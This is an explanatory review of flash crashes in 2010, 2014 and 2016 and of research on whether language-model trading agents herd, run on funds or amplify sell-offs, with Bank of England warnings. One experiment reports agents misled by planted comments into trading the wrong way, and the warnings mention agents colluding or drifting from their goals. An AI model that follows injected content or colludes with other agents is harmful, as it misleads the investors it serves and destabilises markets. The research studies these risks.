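More than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. The researchers classified an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day but never held much compared with the amount it traded. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of trading volume before the day of the crash and 29% on that day.

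These 16 accounts were too small to absorb the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to profit from price gaps between the two markets.

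Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's trades with price changes, second by second. Market Makers normally bought when the price fell, which slows a fall. High Frequency Traders tended to buy while the price was rising and for a few seconds afterwards, and to sell while it was falling, before reversing within about ten seconds. The Market Makers' pattern changed significantly during the crash, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not.

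High Frequency Traders were also unusually active just before the price moved. In normal trading they made 34% of the sales that filled waiting buy orders. Their share was 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid fell and 15% of the first 100 sold afterwards. They behaved similarly on the day of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as quote sniping, in which a fast trader sells to a slower one who has not yet lowered an outdated bid.

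The traders could have worsened the crash even though their pattern didn't change. Selling a moment before the price ticks down costs someone a few dollars when thousands of buy orders are waiting, but the same habit can push the price down a long way when there are almost none. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further. Kyle argues that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. That is convincing for the thirteen minutes as a whole, but less so for the last seconds, when selling 1,100 contracts was enough to move the price by more than 1%.

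In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they are more cautious and write that the statistics describe how holdings and prices moved together but do not establish which caused which. The records also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show who withdrew the missing buy orders.

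### Other explanations of the 2010 crash

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* argues that the importance of an order depends on how quickly a particular market normally does business. By this measure, the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts in 2010 was far outside the usual range, although it was only 3% of a normal day's volume. The selling in four earlier episodes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, was also far outside the range. The data firm Nanex rejected the fund's role in the 2010 crash, arguing that its program only placed offers and waited for buyers, and so never pushed the price down itself. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the fund's trades and found that about half came from market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

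Menkveld and Yueshen blame the crash on a broken link between markets. The SPY fund follows the same index as the E-mini, so their prices normally move together. If the E-mini becomes cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY until the gap closes. A large seller of E-minis can therefore reach buyers in both markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach buyers in only one market, and the price there has to fall much further.

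*Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's summary of the research for INSEAD Knowledge, reports that prices in different markets moved apart just before the crash. The shares that first showed such gaps were also the first to crash. At the widest point, traders were offering E-minis for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. Anyone able to trade in both markets could have made over $500 per contract with almost no risk. Yueshen estimates that the broken link between markets cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2% to 6% of the value of its contracts.

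In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The gaps came before the steepest fall, but the selling had begun earlier, and arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were already moving too fast. In that case, their withdrawal made the crash worse but did not start it. The paper's explanation is compatible with that of the regulators, who also found that arbitrageurs had spread the early selling to the stock market.

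US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing (placing large orders without intending to trade, to mislead others) on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about whether those orders contributed to the crash. Yueshen lists a fraudulent trader, a large sell order and a technical fault as possible causes, and concludes that nobody yet knows the true cause.

### US government bonds in 2014

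On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, the yield on the ten-year US government bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose again. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the price briefly rose by roughly 1.4%. That is small compared with the 2010 crash, but it was exceptional for the US government bond market, one of the largest in the world. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998 it had moved more on only three days, each time because of a major policy announcement.

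The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with four other agencies, found no single cause for the rally. Retail sales figures released at 8:30 were only slightly worse than expected and could not explain a rally more than an hour later. Between the release and the rally, the number of orders waiting in the market fell sharply.

During the twelve minutes, the two main groups of traders protected themselves differently. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Firms trading with their own money, many of them at high speed, kept this gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. These firms already accounted for more than half of trading, and their share grew during the rally. Some bought aggressively as the price rose, while others continued to offer bonds for sale.

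Investors' overall holdings changed little in those minutes. The agencies could therefore attribute part of the day's movement, but not the sudden rise and fall, to investors changing their positions. They also found many cancelled orders and many trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller, but could not say whether either had contributed.

This market had become cheaper to trade in on ordinary days as fast electronic trading grew. The agencies ask whether the trade-off might be rare but severe disruptions. Answering that would require comparing how often such disruptions happened before and after the change, which can't be done with one day's records.

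### Sterling in 2016

On 7 October 2016, the pound lost nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds and regained most of it within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). It was early morning in Asia, and few people were trading the currency.

BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report for a committee of central banks, attributes the pound's fall to a combination of factors, especially the time of day and automatic selling. Some of this selling came from stop orders, as in 2010, and some from banks that had sold options on the pound. An option that lets its owner sell pounds at a fixed price becomes more valuable as the pound falls, so the bank that sold it loses money. To offset the loss, the bank sells pounds, and it has to sell more the further the pound falls. Its sales have the same effect on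 the price as a trend-follower's, even if the bank does not expect a further fall.

*The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, a Bank of England paper, compared the pound's fall with the amount of selling and found that many small sell orders could account for the first part of the fall, given how quiet the market was. The pound then fell further than the observed selling could explain, probably because there were too few buyers. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that investment banks and other dealers had left the market, which amplified the fall. The regulator could not say precisely what started it.

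### When a trading pause helps

An automatic pause probably helped to end the 2010 crash, but another may have made the 2016 one worse. The exchange that paused the E-mini also paused sterling futures during the 2016 fall. Most sterling trading takes place directly between banks and other dealers, and this market stayed open. Dealers use futures prices to judge what the pound is worth, and use the contracts to offset their risk. Without them, buying pounds carried a larger and less certain risk, which gave dealers a good reason to stop. The Bank of England paper describes this as a possible but unproven explanation for the second part of the fall.

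The difference may be due to which market paused. New information usually reached US share prices first through the E-mini, so its pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return to the market where the crash had begun. In 2016 the pause stopped trading in the smaller market while selling continued in the larger one. In 2014 the bond market had no automatic pause for direct trades in bonds, yet the price reversed within minutes, so a reversal after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it.

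US exchanges now also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. The 15-second wait prevents a single mistaken order from stopping trading, but a fall can be over before the pause begins. The last part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 took half a second.

### Missing buyers and inflated prices

These crashes differ from the laboratory bubbles, which built up over many periods because people agreed on forecasts that were too high. In 2010 and 2016, prices fell far below what most traders thought the assets were worth, then recovered within minutes. In 2014, sellers rather than buyers were missing, and the price jumped. All of these movements could happen without anyone being wrong about fundamental value. The pricing equation used in the forecasting experiments cannot produce such a crash unless forecasts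 collapse, because it assumes that every trader is always ready to trade.

Bubbles and flash crashes both involve positive feedback. In a bubble, a price change leads to new orders by changing people's forecasts. In a flash crash, a price change can trigger orders without any forecast, through a stop order or a bank's hedging rule. Limits on holdings also matter more in a crash, because an intermediary that buys from every seller soon holds more than it can afford to lose.

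The official accounts of all three events cite heavy orders, hedging and missing quotes, not programs that learn. The fund's program in 2010 followed a fixed rule, as do stop orders. Less is known about the high-frequency traders, because trading records show what an account bought and sold but not how its program chose those trades. Some of these programs may have adjusted to past results, but a crash of a few minutes would give them little time to learn from it. The reinforcement learners needed millions of periods to find profitable strategies. These events therefore provide evidence about fast programs and thin markets, but little about what learning agents would do.

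### Adding language models to a 2010-sized crash

Language models could deepen a crash, as stop orders can, if many of them sell whenever the price falls. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They recorded how three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded a single position. They then put hundreds of agents that followed the recorded decisions into an artificial market and subjected it to a crash about as large as that of 2010.

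The price fell by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, compared with 9.2% without them. The extra fall disappeared when Wang and Saxena added automatic halts or strict loss limits that worked outside the model and so did not have to wait for its next answer.

The 17.3% figure is not a forecast for real markets, because the effect of 400 sellers depends on how much each one holds and how many buyers they face, and the researchers chose both for the simulation. The agents also repeated decisions the models had made beforehand, so they could not learn during the crash that waiting would have been more profitable. Some real agents might buy after a steep fall, which would help the price recover. The result depends above all on hundreds of agents selling for the same reason at almost the same time, which is more likely if their owners all use the same few models.

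## Many investors using similar models

Investors may sell at the same moment because they copy one another or because they separately reach the same decision. Strictly, only copying is herding, which means following other people's trades instead of one's own information. If a thousand people ask the same language model about a piece of bad news and all get advice to sell, they may all sell without knowing about one another. Central banks sometimes call both cases "herding", although the remedies differ. Hiding other investors' trades could prevent copying, but it wouldn't stop investors from acting on identical advice.

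### Traders who ignore one another

Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns, and each can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each has a private signal of good or bad news, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and a computerised market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given those trades.

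In the first version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 if the first trader buys, and rises to 84 if the second does too. If the third trader then receives a bad signal, that trader should sell, because two good signals and one bad one make the asset worth 70 on average. Copying earlier trades is never profitable in this version, because the price already reflects what those trades revealed.

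In the second version, the market maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that any news exists, so two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that the earlier buyers probably received good signals. Even after a bad signal, this trader should value the asset at about 69, so the profitable choice is to herd and buy.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all much older than the best models of late 2026. In each round, the traders said what they would do for each of the two possible signals. The table compares the models' average with the professionals' results.

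| Decision | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news, sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing after the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade after either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing after either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The models never herded. When they planned the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", and the models did so more often than the professionals.

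The agents' explanations suggest a less flattering reason. In nearly two-thirds of them, the agent valued the asset using only its own signal, at 70 after good news and 30 after bad, as if the earlier trades had revealed nothing. One agent planned to buy at 15.52 even after bad news because it valued the asset at 30, but given the earlier trades, the asset was worth only about 7. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but the agents did not herd in any of them.

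The models did herd when Hansen and Lee told them in each round whether following the crowd was the best choice. With this information, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Nova Pro still never herded. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore introduce herding that the original model did not show.

Agents that ignore one another can still act alike. In one round, with the price at 30, all the Claude 3.5 agents planned to do nothing after bad news, because each valued the asset at exactly 30. If every trader in the first version calculated values this way, nobody would buy at 70 or above, so the price could never rise past 70, even if all eight traders had good news.

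Changing the labels caused a larger shared error. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was hardly affected. Giving the agents different personalities or changing the value of their earnings made little difference.

### Leaving a fund before it fails

Investors in a mutual fund have a stronger reason to consider what the others will do, because if many withdraw at once, the fund may be unable to pay those who stay. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarise their study *Ex Machina*, in which Q-learning programs and language models had to decide whether to leave such a fund.

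Suppose each investor in a fund can withdraw 1 today or wait. Those who wait receive 1.20 if the fund survives and nothing if it fails, and it fails if more than 40% of investors withdraw. An investor who expects the others to wait does better by waiting, and one who expects them to withdraw does better by withdrawing. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, so the game has two equilibria. A very strong fund could repay everyone, and a very weak one would fail even if everyone stayed, so the two equilibria exist only for funds in between.

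The Q-learners all withdrew, even from funds that could have survived everyone leaving. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose the fund fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to withdrawals, so staying pays 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14 on average. If a program starts with this correct estimate and gives each new result a weight of 15%, a single failure lowers the estimate to 0.97, less than the certain payment of 1 for leaving.

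From then on the program leaves the fund, just as the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study stopped placing large orders after bad luck. That mistake raised all the speculators' profits, whereas the investors here all lose by leaving a sound fund.

The language models never left a strong fund. For funds of middling strength, however, identical copies with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and others stayed. The instructions favoured neither prediction. In the example above, the fund survives if 30% of investors leave, but if 50% do, it fails and the other half lose everything. The outcome is therefore hard to predict, because a small change in the share of investors who leave can decide it.

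Anand and colleagues then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The language models' expectations became more similar, and the models took the same action. An agent with good news can infer that the others probably also have good news and will stay. The Q-learners did not respond to this information, because they had learned from past payments to leave.

The researchers inferred the agents' expectations from the agents' written reasoning, which is weaker evidence than the change in the agents' actions after they received private information. Agreement makes a fund safer only if the agents agree to stay in it. They could all leave together if their information is bad enough.

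### Better prices and a shared mistake

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula to show how much of the agents' shared mistakes remains in the average trade of N agents:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's trades after removing the part that corrects mispricing, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. The researchers estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so adding agents can never reduce the variance below about half its value for a single agent. If the agents were independent, a thousand of them would reduce it almost to zero.

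To obtain these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and fundamental value, then measured how correlated the remainder was for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that scored better on general tests of ability. It did not differ significantly between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies, so buying models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to.

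The 21 pairs provide weaker evidence on ability than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. Less capable models may also answer more randomly, which would lower their correlation with any other model. The responses the models shared were not necessarily mistakes, since they could include sensible reactions to an analyst's opinion.

The researchers next simulated a market for one asset, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each simulation, they replaced noise traders with copies of one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. With all three models, the price followed the asset's value more closely as more noise traders were replaced. When only language models traded, the remaining pricing error was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest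 orders for a given mispricing. The improvement is unsurprising because the language models received an estimate of the asset's value, while the noise traders traded at random.

Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that this estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the price is 100 and the asset's value has risen to 120. An agent that believes the comments lowers its estimate to between 84 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. When only language models traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku 54% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. With mixed, neutral comments, all three always traded in the right direction.

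Having more language-model agents therefore made prices better when their shared information was accurate and much worse when it was false. The false comments told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether agents follow instructions. It covered only three models, so it does not establish that more capable models make markets riskier. Each market used a single model, so the experiment could not show whether mixing models would have helped, but it probably would not have helped much, since all three were misled by the same comments.

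### Crowded holdings and synchronised selling

Researchers cannot tell from a market with one asset whether investors are moving between shares or leaving the market. Both have caused trouble before. In August 2007, the problem was crowded holdings, as investment funds that held similar assets sold them at the same time. In October 1987, the problem was synchronised selling, when funds worth $60 billion to $90 billion were using portfolio insurance, a formula for selling as prices fall.

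*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates both in a market of 20 large US shares, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an AI agent that picks shares, checks risk every day and trades. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models, including those by Ross and colleagues.

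In this simulation, 40% of the variation in an agent's opinions is personal to its client. Of the remaining 60%, the model assumes that 48% is common to all AI providers and 52% is specific to one. Kohli takes the providers' shares from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Two randomly chosen agents then use the same provider with a probability of 0.66, and the average correlation between their opinions is:

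0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

According to Ross and colleagues' formula, with this correlation of 0.49, the average opinion of a very large group varies as much as the average opinion of about two independent investors (1/0.49). Spreading the clients over a very large number of small providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

These similar opinions produced crowded holdings but little selling of the market as a whole. An agent that starts to prefer one share usually sells another to buy it. If a million agents do the same, one price rises and the other falls, while the index hardly moves. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their opinions, price distortions between shares grew by about a third, but the largest falls in the index did not.

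The falls in the index came mainly from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduce their client's shareholdings when the portfolio becomes too volatile. The limit is an annual volatility of 6% for a cautious client with 30% in shares and 18% for a bold one with 90%. But the bold client's portfolio is also about three times as volatile, so both clients reach their limits when the market's volatility passes roughly 20%. If it rises to 30%, both clients' agents sell about a third of their shares. Another rule, which 30% of the agents use, halves a client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%.

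Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the index down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days.

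The next table shows how various changes affected these falls when the agents managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large AI providers | 0% |
| More personal opinions | +6% |
| Large random variations added to opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on very busy days | −35% |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
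| The last three changes together | −63% |

Each comparison used the same clients, opinions and underlying returns, so the percentage differences are more reliable than the absolute sizes of the falls, which varied considerably between sets of runs. The fall was 1.41% in one set and 1.95% in another with what appear to be the same settings.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. For agents with volatility limits, varying the limits across agents reduced the falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by only 19%. These agents all measure the same market volatility, and trading more slowly does not change that. For agents that sell after a loss, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, while varying the thresholds across agents had no clear effect. Clients with different shareholdings already reach the 15% loss threshold at different times.

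Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three remedies combined. In 2008 they would have made the market's low slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached it. Rules like these are therefore most dangerous in a fast crash.

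The finding that more providers make no difference depends on the agents mostly comparing one share with another and seldom becoming pessimistic about all shares at once. When Kohli made every provider's model pessimistic for five days, the agents pushed the index down by about 1.2%, however many providers there were. When only one provider's model was affected, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Having more providers therefore limits the damage from one faulty model, but not from false information that affects every model.

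The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy when the agents push prices too low. These investors could make the falls smaller, but they could also make them worse by selling first if they expected the agents to sell.

### Warnings and actual use

The Bank of England's warnings became stronger during 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms intend to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

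At a European Central Bank forum in June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their goals drifted from the original ones (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Possible safeguards include market-wide limits similar to circuit breakers and agents whose goals take account of public policy.

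Two further warnings followed in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned of collusion between trading agents, larger price swings and threats to liquidity. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The committee warned that these agents could amplify volatility and the pressure on firms to find cash.

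These warnings concern what agents could do if firms used them more widely. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading programs based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The two statements are compatible, because a program can use machine learning to predict prices or split up orders without choosing its own strategy.

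Private investors may already be relying on language models. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolio. The survey does not show how often investors followed the tools' advice or how much money was involved. Chatbot use also only roughly indicates how much money depends on each provider's model.

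The warnings rest partly on past crashes. In 1987, many investors using portfolio insurance sold because they followed similar rules, and in the crashes of 2010 and 2016, traders withdrew from the market. Those events show that synchronised selling and a lack of buyers can cause severe falls, but none of them involved language models. The evidence that language models would react alike comes from experiments and simulations, as does the evidence for collusion between learning speculators. For collusion on product prices, there is also evidence from higher margins at German petrol stations.

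The Bank of England is now running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank pointed to its tests of AI risks when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Such experiments can compare designs before firms adopt them, but they cannot show how much real money would move at once.

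Kohli proposes that supervisors measure this directly. Each investment platform would add up its clients' trades, and the supervisor would see only the total for all platforms, with a little random noise added to protect privacy. Across 80 simulated economies, an index based on these totals, share prices and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices explained 56% of the variation in later price falls, while the concentration of AI providers explained none of it. Kohli tested the index only on economies generated by the same simulation, so supervisors would have to check it against real trading data before relying on it.
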